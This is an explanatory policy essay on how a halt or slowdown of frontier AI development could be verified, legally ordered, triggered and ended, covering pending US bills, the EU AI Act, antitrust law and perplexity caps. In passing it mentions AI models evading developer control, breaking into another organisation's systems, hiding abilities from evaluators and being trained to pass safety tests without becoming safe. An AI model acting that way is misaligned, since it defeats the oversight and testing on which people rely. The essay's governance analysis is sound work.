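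INF inspectors looked for objects that no party was allowed to have. Most AI halts would leave chips legal and forbid only some uses, so inspectors would have to examine software as well as count hardware. Civilian nuclear inspection is a closer comparison, since uranium also has permitted uses. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework from the IAEA's, and they account for chip-hours much as the IAEA accounts for nuclear material. But inspectors can measure enriched uranium because it is physical material, whereas a finished training run leaves a file that someone can copy and hide. A chip also becomes more useful to a cheat each year as algorithms improve, while a kilogram of uranium does not.

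The history of nuclear testing better supports early preparation. The US government began Project Vela, a research programme on detecting nuclear explosions, in 1959, four years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Amodo wants similar programmes for AI. Such an experiment could start with a few racks of chips, and neither government would have to agree to a halt.

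### Would secrecy prevent inspection?

A government might want a halt and still refuse to let inspectors in. Model weights and training methods are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, and some may be military secrets too. An inspector could steal them, and a monitoring device could contain hidden equipment for spying or sabotage. An enemy could even use a list of data centres to choose targets in a war. A stolen model can't be taken back, so even a small chance of theft might make a government refuse.

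Baker and colleagues think careful design could reduce these risks. Inspectors would provide and guard the computers inside a trusted cluster, while the country under inspection controlled the building around it. That country could block radio signals, search people on their way out, and let only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", leave the room. Both sides would use the same monitoring devices, keep them off the internet, and take some apart to look for hidden parts. The Institute for Progress suggests that a trusted AI system could examine the secret material, answer only the agreed question, and then have its memory wiped. The United States and the Soviet Union gave each other lists of potential targets when they disclosed where their nuclear bases were.

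These are good answers in principle, and limiting the output to a few words would make it much harder to steal a model. But they all require secure hardware, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security chip they had obtained. A cautious government could reasonably wait for years of adversarial testing before letting a rival's equipment near its best models.

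A party would have less reason to refuse inspections if its data centres were switched off, since inspectors can confirm that a building has no power without seeing any code. Secrecy is therefore a bigger obstacle to pacing than to a complete shutdown. In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, says a treaty to pause training today would probably mean such a shutdown, checked by inspectors and satellites.

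## Who could lawfully order a halt or agree to one?

A company can lawfully stop its own AI work whenever it likes. It is harder to force a company to stop, or for competitors to agree to stop together. As of early December 2026, the United States has no statute written for halting frontier AI development. Congress and California are considering several bills, but most would let an official stop one dangerous model in an emergency, and only a couple would let anyone slow the whole field.

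### What governments can already do

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks its own. A promise to pause therefore has some legal force if it is in the framework. But the developer writes the framework and can weaken it, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

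The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already order companies to give all their compute to customers, but it is unclear what law would support such an order. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to ordering American staff in the United States to stop training. A president could act without a statute and hope the courts agreed, but the best-known precedent is discouraging. In 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

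Companies might obey an order to halt even if its legal basis were doubtful. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as de facto approval before release, and reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. A company that wants government contracts and export licences has good reasons not to challenge an order in court. Such informal pressure works only while the company expects to lose less by obeying than by suing, which might not be true of a long halt.

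The European Union has the clearest power in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model and, under Article 93, ask the developer to reduce a systemic risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

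However, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Commission's guidelines count a model's lifecycle from the start of its main pre-training run, so a regulator could argue that the Act covers training, but this would be a weak basis for stopping a run. A developer could also comply with an order to withdraw a model by leaving the European market, and keep training in the United States.

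### Stopping one model in an emergency

The most detailed emergency power is in section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan led in July. Congress has not passed it. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

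The process would start with a provisional order, which the Secretary could issue on a preliminary judgment. If the danger was too urgent for a warning, the order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order lasting 90 days. The Secretary could renew the final order any number of times, with a new finding each time.

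The government could therefore stop a company for about six weeks before a court looked at the evidence, since only constitutional claims could go to court earlier. A federal court in Washington could then overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. This is a sensible compromise between speed and oversight, because the company gets a hearing and the government does not have to win a lawsuit before ordering a halt.

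Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. A company might pay that if it thought it was about to win the race, so the possible ten-year prison sentences for wilful violations are probably the stronger deterrent.

Section 8 would be much less useful for pausing the field. Each order must name a developer and its models, so stopping five companies would take findings about all five. Someone who wanted a pause because alignment research was falling behind, but who foresaw no particular disaster, could not honestly make the required finding. The definition of a frontier model also covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a company's lawyers could argue that a first training run is not covered until it passes that threshold.

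The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would give the decision to a different department. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Roll Call reports that loss of control is one of the emergencies that would justify an order, and that defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count.

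Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, and shut a model down completely. All three measures apply to a model that is already running. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model whose training compute cost more than $100 million, so it could miss a well-funded laboratory that had built a dangerous model but sold nothing. FRONTIER's emergency orders have no revenue threshold.

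Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, uses almost the same measure of harm as FRONTIER. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. The important difference is that under FRONTIER the Secretary stops the model and the company may later go to court, while under Anthropic's draft a judge in Washington would first have to agree to the halt, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

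Requiring a judge's approval adds another step that must succeed. If a halt has three steps that each succeed 80% of the time, it works in 51% of cases, and adding a judge who agrees 80% of the time would lower that to 41%. But a judge would also block some false alarms and some abuses, and people who think catastrophe is unlikely would value this protection more.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and may make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. The draft could well have that effect if it replaced the looser powers the government now uses. FRONTIER has a similar feature, since section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill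 after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise its draft after the criticism.

Two proposals from November 2026 also include emergency powers. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the release of their draft text to 2 December. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". On 18 November, California published recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that neither phrase is a measurement, so whoever holds the power would have to decide what it means under pressure.

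The table compares the powers as they stood in early December 2026. Federal courts can normally review an agency's final orders, and legislators who want a different arrangement have to write it into the bill.

| Power and status | Who decides | Legal standard | Reaches training? | Speed | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | Measure is necessary and appropriate | Mostly not | No fixed timetable | EU Court of Justice |
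| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced | Homeland Security, after consultation | Emergency such as loss of control | Not clearly | Meant for emergencies | Federal courts by default |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, and internal use | Same day if urgent | Hearing, then courts in Washington |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Commerce | Serious and immediate danger | Yes, through separate limits on development | Emergency orders first, most other measures after 18 months | Sponsors promise due process |
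| California, recommendations only | The state | An emergency | Yes, through a cap on self-improvement | Immediate shutdown | Legislature would have to settle it |
| Anthropic's draft, under revision | A judge in Washington | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | No, only release and use | After the judge agrees | Judge rules beforehand |

These laws would also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while FRONTIER's threshold is ten times that. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could therefore face European restrictions but no American emergency order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope may seem small but have often held up legislation. Different thresholds would also make it harder for several countries to stop under the same conditions,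 which Anthropic thinks a useful pause requires.

### Slowing the whole field

The draft SAFE AI Act includes powers that could be used outside emergencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or the inputs used to develop them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The power to require limits could support something like the AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares. The center could use it before any disaster was imminent and apply the same limits to every company.

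The difficulty is that most of the bill's measures, including those to pace the whole field, would take effect 18 months after it became law. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to stop a single model almost immediately. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the other measures would start in July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI expects AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of its research.

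California's recommendations include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also require independent testing throughout training, which would give officials evidence for setting a cap. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). But an ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent. The state could issue orders to the many frontier companies based there, although a company with data centres in Texas would probably argue that California had no power over those data centres.

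A federal law could override the state's powers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed by July, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state AI laws. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also have blocked state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. But by December, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of three leading bills (the SAFE AI Act, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act) would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, so a government could slow deployment by refusing licences, but a company could keep training.

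Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 23 September would instead permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Because this is a decision to stop, made in advance, someone who is unsure whether superintelligence should ever exist could support a standby power and still oppose the bill. The new department might help with pause readiness, since it would presumably employ the people who could run a temporary halt, but Congress could create such a department without the ban.

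None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would have let the federal government block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that two weeks later the talks had stalled. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

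### Why competing laboratories may not be allowed to agree

If governments are slow, the laboratories could in principle agree among themselves to pause, but the Sherman Act of 1890, the main US competition law, is a serious obstacle. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. A few kinds of agreement are illegal automatically, whatever their purpose, including agreements to restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to restrict output, since competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

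The legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. Felstead applies the law to the *Coordinated Pausing* scheme, in which developers stop work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each laboratory decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still restricts another company's output. A formal agreement among the laboratories carries the most risk. The features that would make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, mutual checks and penalties for leaving, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

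Arguing that they were preventing a catastrophe might not help the laboratories, even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding because it said price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so companies could not argue that competition itself was too dangerous for their industry.

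A 1984 decision could help laboratories defend an agreement to pause. The Court was considering the National Collegiate Athletic Association's limits on televised college football. Such a restriction on output would normally be automatically illegal, but the Court applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things. The association still lost. Laboratories could argue that safe frontier AI also requires some cooperation. Felstead thinks a court might view a monitored pause more favorably if it starts only after a failed test, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product.

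A company's lawyers would still have to advise it before any court had ruled. If the company guessed wrong, it could owe successful plaintiffs three times their damages, and state attorneys general could bring cases even if the federal government approved of the pause. Felstead concludes that Anthropic's lawyers may have good reason to advise against joining a pause under current law.

The most reliable solution is for the government to order the halt. If a statute required every developer to stop at a specified capability level, the companies would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement. This is an underrated benefit of the SAFE AI Act's proposed limits on capability growth. An informal request from an official would protect companies much less, because it would not oblige anyone to stop.

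Congress could also create an exemption from competition law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already gives companies a defence against competition lawsuits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Such agreements are usually meant to increase production, so lawyers would have to argue that they can also cover reducing it. A new exemption written for AI safety would be clearer, and Congress could limit it to agency-approved pauses with a fixed end date. Felstead warns that a general exemption could become cover for ordinary collusion.

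Without action by Congress, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance explaining when they would weigh a pause under the rule of reason. They have opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several commenters have asked them to protect cooperation on safety. New guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but it would not bind states or private plaintiffs.

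A safety standard might work for a milder kind of pacing. Under existing law, if a recognised standards body notifies the federal authorities, courts judge its standard-setting under the rule of reason, and it pays only actual damages if it loses an antitrust case. The body could publish tests that a model should pass before further training, and each company could decide whether to follow them. This arrangement looks much more like an ordinary engineering standard than a promise to stop together, though a court might still treat it as such a promise if the standard existed only to make everyone stop on the same day.

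All these remedies are American. The EU and China have their own bans on agreements to limit output, so a pause that affected their markets would need legal protection there too.

### Who should make the decision?

The company that builds a model has the best experts, will usually see the danger first, and can stop work within minutes. But it is also the least independent party, because it would lose money and perhaps its lead by stopping. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups argued in a September letter to Senate leaders that government must therefore set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). Outside auditors would help, but some proposals would leave them dependent on the companies too. Anthropic's draft, for example, would let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

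An agency can act almost as fast if it already has people inside the companies. Without them, it may have to rely on what the companies tell it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework in which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation must test models before release but cannot block them. Companies may release a model if the tests are not finished by a deadline, so the requirement is weak if the agency is short of staff. The institute notes that with only about five frontier laboratories, the government could test their models itself, perhaps faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. The SAFE AI Act takes this approach by placing government evaluators inside companies, whereas FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verification organisations.

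Access to evidence seems more important than the choice between Commerce and Homeland Security. Commerce already houses the government's AI testing body, but the department's mission also includes promoting American business. Homeland Security has more experience with cyberattacks and other emergencies. At either department, a political appointee would make the final decision. FRONTIER would require the Secretary of Commerce to consult an under secretary for AI security, but the under secretary could not veto an order or force one.

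Giving the power to an agency means that someone has to write down the evidence and defend it later, but it does not put the power beyond the president's control, because the president can dismiss either secretary. A president acting alone could bring in the armed forces and intelligence agencies and negotiate with other leaders better than any department could. That would matter in an international crisis, but it also makes the president's power the easiest to abuse. A president might halt one company because its chief executive had criticised the government, or spare another because its owner was a donor. Orders that name a single company are particularly open to such abuse, so a rule that applied equally to every developer would be safer for a general pause.

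Courts are the most independent of the five candidates and the least expert. In an urgent case, a judge can block something within hours, but would have to assess technical and perhaps secret evidence in that time, with a well-funded company disputing it. Judges are probably more useful for reviewing a halt than for starting one.

No national authority can order foreign companies to pause, and an international body could prevent a halt from favouring one country. But no existing international body has the power to halt AI development, and governments would be reluctant to grant such power over their own companies. Even under MIRI's draft treaty, a lasting change to the limits on training would need both American and Chinese consent. It seems more realistic for an international body to check the evidence and monitor compliance while each government orders its own companies to stop.

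In an emergency, it is probably best for an agency to order a short halt and for a court to decide whether a longer one is lawful. FRONTIER comes close to this arrangement. An industry-wide pause can usually wait a few weeks, so there is less reason to let one official order it alone. Congress could also require a vote if the pause lasted more than a few months.

Almost all the safeguards in these proposals are meant to prevent officials from stopping a model without good reason. They do much less about officials who fail to stop a dangerous one. Under FRONTIER, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). If the Secretary issued an order, Congress would have to be notified within three days. Section 8 sets no deadline for notifying Congress if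 the Secretary decides not to act on the warning.

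## What evidence should start a halt, and what should end it?

A trigger is the evidence or event that starts a halt, or starts a decision on whether to halt. The emergency bills in Congress leave the choice of trigger largely to whoever has the power to order a halt, but developers and researchers have suggested more specific triggers: a dangerous capability found in tests, a speed-up in AI research, a serious incident, an assessed level of risk, or a general measure of capability.

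### Tests, faster research, incidents and risk estimates

Companies' own safety policies mostly rely on capability tests. Developers decide in advance which abilities would be intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a possible test in which novices simulate the core steps of an attack with and without a model's help. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. A large difference would be a fairly concrete reason to stop work on that model. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey in which 93% of 51 experts thought laboratories should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

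People can only test for dangers they have thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that most got close to zero for plans to identify unknown risks. Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and a trigger set at 95% would never go off. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role governments and companies expect of them.

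A speed-up in AI research could give an earlier warning than any particular dangerous ability. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes the speed-up or expects it. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

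Five days earlier METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

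It is sensible to trigger a halt based on an expected speed-up if the speed-up could come quickly, since waiting to observe it would use up the time a halt is meant to provide. However, nobody can check a forecast when it is made, and a company that would rather not stop can forecast a smaller speed-up. METR thought Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. The redactions may well have been justified, but they mean that a rival asked to stop because of this evidence would have to take METR's word for it. A government body that could read the unredacted file in confidence would help.

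The right quantity to measure isn't settled either. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), OpenAI reported in early September that AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. But a laboratory could triple its agents' work without tripling the speed of its research.

Incidents, such as OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face in July, are harder to dispute than forecasts. But an incident may come too late, and a frightening one may turn out to be mostly the fault of whoever set up the test. Near misses would make a better trigger than disasters if companies had to report them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, supports a duty to notify an organisation promptly if a model circumvents the organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys its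 protected systems or confidential information.

A ceiling on assessed risk, which the AI Futures Project prefers, could take all of this evidence into account, but experience hardly tests the risk estimates. If one assessor puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% a month and another at 2%, the first would expect an 89% chance of getting through a year safely and the second a 78% chance, so a year without a catastrophe does very little to show which is right. Companies have also avoided saying how much risk they would accept. All twelve in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on defining that level.

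### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an industry slowdown on the same day the company reported its agents' workload. Lehane cited Pachocki's essay on 9 September and asked for shared safety bars to determine when and how development should slow or stop, though neither man had yet said what to measure. Lehane wrote that meeting the bars should come first if developers could not meet them without slowing capability growth.

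Pachocki suggested something on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. The model goes through a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also known as pre-training loss:

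log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better: a model that always gave the right token a 37% chance would score 0.99, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would score 0.69.

On a perplexity measure using a set of OpenAI's own source code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Soon after OpenAI's researchers switched to the recent model, they were posting solutions to long-open mathematical problems one after another. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones. Perplexity is attractive as a trigger for a halt mainly because it doesn't saturate the way exams do and nobody has to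 guess which danger will appear first.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, and would then set the next limit. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued more generally for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

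Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

First, loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures from Kaplan's reply that compare loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902), but their capability scores were 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss (0.876) but scored only 137. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in loss between GPT-4 and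 GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A limit on loss at about GPT-4's level might therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and not much else until late 2025.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough estimate of how much progress would continue under a cap. It compares open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% range 35 to 75%). If the same holds for the leading closed models, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly if a cap left developers with no other way to improve.

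Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can raise a model's perplexity without making it much less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it would satisfy any limit on how low perplexity may go, while being nearly as useful as before. Auditors would catch this, but they might miss a subtler version, and some honest changes to training would be hard to classify.

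Even if nobody cheats, scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable, because laboratories divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise (the sum in the formula, before dividing by N) of 90. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, they score 0.90 and 0.72. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted cap would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would mostly fix this, and several OpenAI employees replied that adjusting was not hard.

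The third and most worrying drawback is that a cap on pre-training would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that developers could also spend the time looking for better ways to train. Kaplan would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

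Larsen and colleagues agree with much of this criticism but still think a perplexity cap would be good if a reasonable third party adjudicated it. They reason that it would slow something down and that companies could add to the standard later. Those reasons seem sound, but the figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 suggest that perplexity would be more useful as one of several warning signs than as the limit itself.

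### Most alarms would probably be false

Every kind of trigger can go off when there is no danger and stay silent when there is:

| Trigger | A likely false alarm | A likely miss |
|---|---|---|
| Capability test | The model passes a test that is easier than real life | The model hides the ability, or nobody tests for it |
| Faster AI research | Productivity figures overstate the real gain | The company's forecast is too modest |
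| Incident | Someone misconfigured a test | The first incident is the catastrophe |
| Assessed risk | Assessors are too cautious | Assessors give in to pressure |
| Perplexity | A better predictor already has good safeguards | The ability comes from reinforcement learning |

False alarms matter a great deal if real danger is rare. Suppose real danger arises in 2% of quarters, and an alarm sounds in 90% of dangerous quarters and 5% of safe ones. Over 1,000 quarters, it would sound in 18 of the 20 dangerous quarters and 49 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 67 alarms, about 27%, would be real.

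The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common danger is. If danger arose in 10% of quarters, 67% of alarms would be real, but if it arose in 0.5%, only 8% would be. People who agree on how good the alarm is can therefore disagree about whether to act on it.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. There are 49 false alarms for every 18 real ones, so stopping every time is worthwhile if a justified halt prevents at least 2.7 times as much loss as a needless one causes. If the danger were a catastrophe, a week's freeze on one model would easily meet that condition, but a year's halt for the whole industry might not. The greater problem may be political, because the first two alarms have a 53% chance of both being false, and people might then ignore the third.

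Combining indicators helps with this. If three indicators each had the same error rates and failed independently of one another, the results over 1,000 quarters would depend on how many had to go off:

| Rule | Dangerous quarters caught, out of 20 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator alone | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Any of the three | 20 | 140 | 13% |
| At least two of the three | 19 | 7 | 73% |
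| All three | 15 | 0.1 | 99% |

This suggests a graduated response. When any one indicator goes off, which would happen about every year and a half, the response should cause little disruption, for example extra inspections and a short freeze on internal use of the newest model. Two indicators could justify stopping the relevant work at several companies for some weeks. A long halt could require all three, or strong evidence gathered during the shorter halt.

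Real indicators would not be independent, however. A model that could hide its abilities from testers would probably look safe to risk assessors as well. If all three indicators always failed together, three would be no better than one. Using several indicators helps most when they rest on different kinds of evidence, such as test results, records of research speed, and reports from employees.

### Automatic or discretionary?

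An automatic trigger starts a halt as soon as specified evidence appears, while a discretionary one only prompts someone to decide whether to halt. The *Coordinated Pausing* scheme is close to automatic, since every failed evaluation leads to a pause. Companies' current policies are mostly discretionary. Stelling and colleagues found that most describe pausing with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own policy.

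Automatic triggers prevent people with money or votes at stake from delaying a halt. In the earlier illustration of a halt that worked 38% of the time, governments invoked it in only half of the cases where they saw the danger. If they had invoked it every time they saw the danger, it would have worked 76% of the time. But an automatic rule only covers dangers that show up in the chosen measurements. If those measurements detected 60% of dangerous cases, compared with 80% for human judgment, the halt would work 57% of the time, which is still better than 38%.

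An automatic halt also follows every false alarm, and it gives developers a strong reason to keep the measured number from crossing the threshold. Fear of false alarms may also lead them to set the threshold too high. *Coordinated Pausing* argues for a very high threshold because pausing is so intrusive, but also for not missing dangerous models. It does not settle how to balance the two.

It therefore makes sense for a short initial halt to be automatic and for any long halt to require a decision. If officials did nothing, the short halt would stay in place until it expired, whereas under a purely discretionary rule a possibly dangerous model would keep running.

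### How a halt ends

*Coordinated Pausing* sets out five steps, the last of which allows developers to resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds. The pause covers the model that failed and similar ones. Developers also restrict access to similar models already in use and publish no related research. Other developers may learn of the failure from the model's developer, a public announcement or a shared auditor. Before anyone resumes, the failed model's developer isolates it, guards it against theft, studies why it failed, and tries to make it safer.

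This investigation makes the safety thresholds meaningful. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Requiring the developer to explain what went wrong and what has changed would make passing by luck much harder. Developers could also train a model to pass the test without making it safe, so the final test should use tasks they have not seen.

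*Coordinated Pausing* doesn't say where the danger thresholds should be or how similar another model must be for the pause to cover it, which would cause arguments in a real pause. Stelling and colleagues describe a standard risk-management approach that would settle some of these arguments beforehand by pairing each level of risk with a required level of safeguards. A company that reaches a risk level without the required safeguards pauses until it has them. Pachocki's limits work similarly, except that the milestone concerns the whole field's ability to monitor AI.

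Such a condition could keep a halt going for a very long time. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, says that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that nobody is likely to find a way soon. People who think the danger is extreme will accept a long halt, but those who supported a six-month pause will feel cheated. Officials may also be too slow to lift a halt, because they may be blamed for a disaster if they end it too early, while nobody can name the patients who would have lived if it had ended sooner.

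An expiry date has the opposite fault, because the halt ends on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to stop AI progress and then resume from a worse position. A developer that expects the halt to expire also has little reason to spend money on safeguards, because it can wait.

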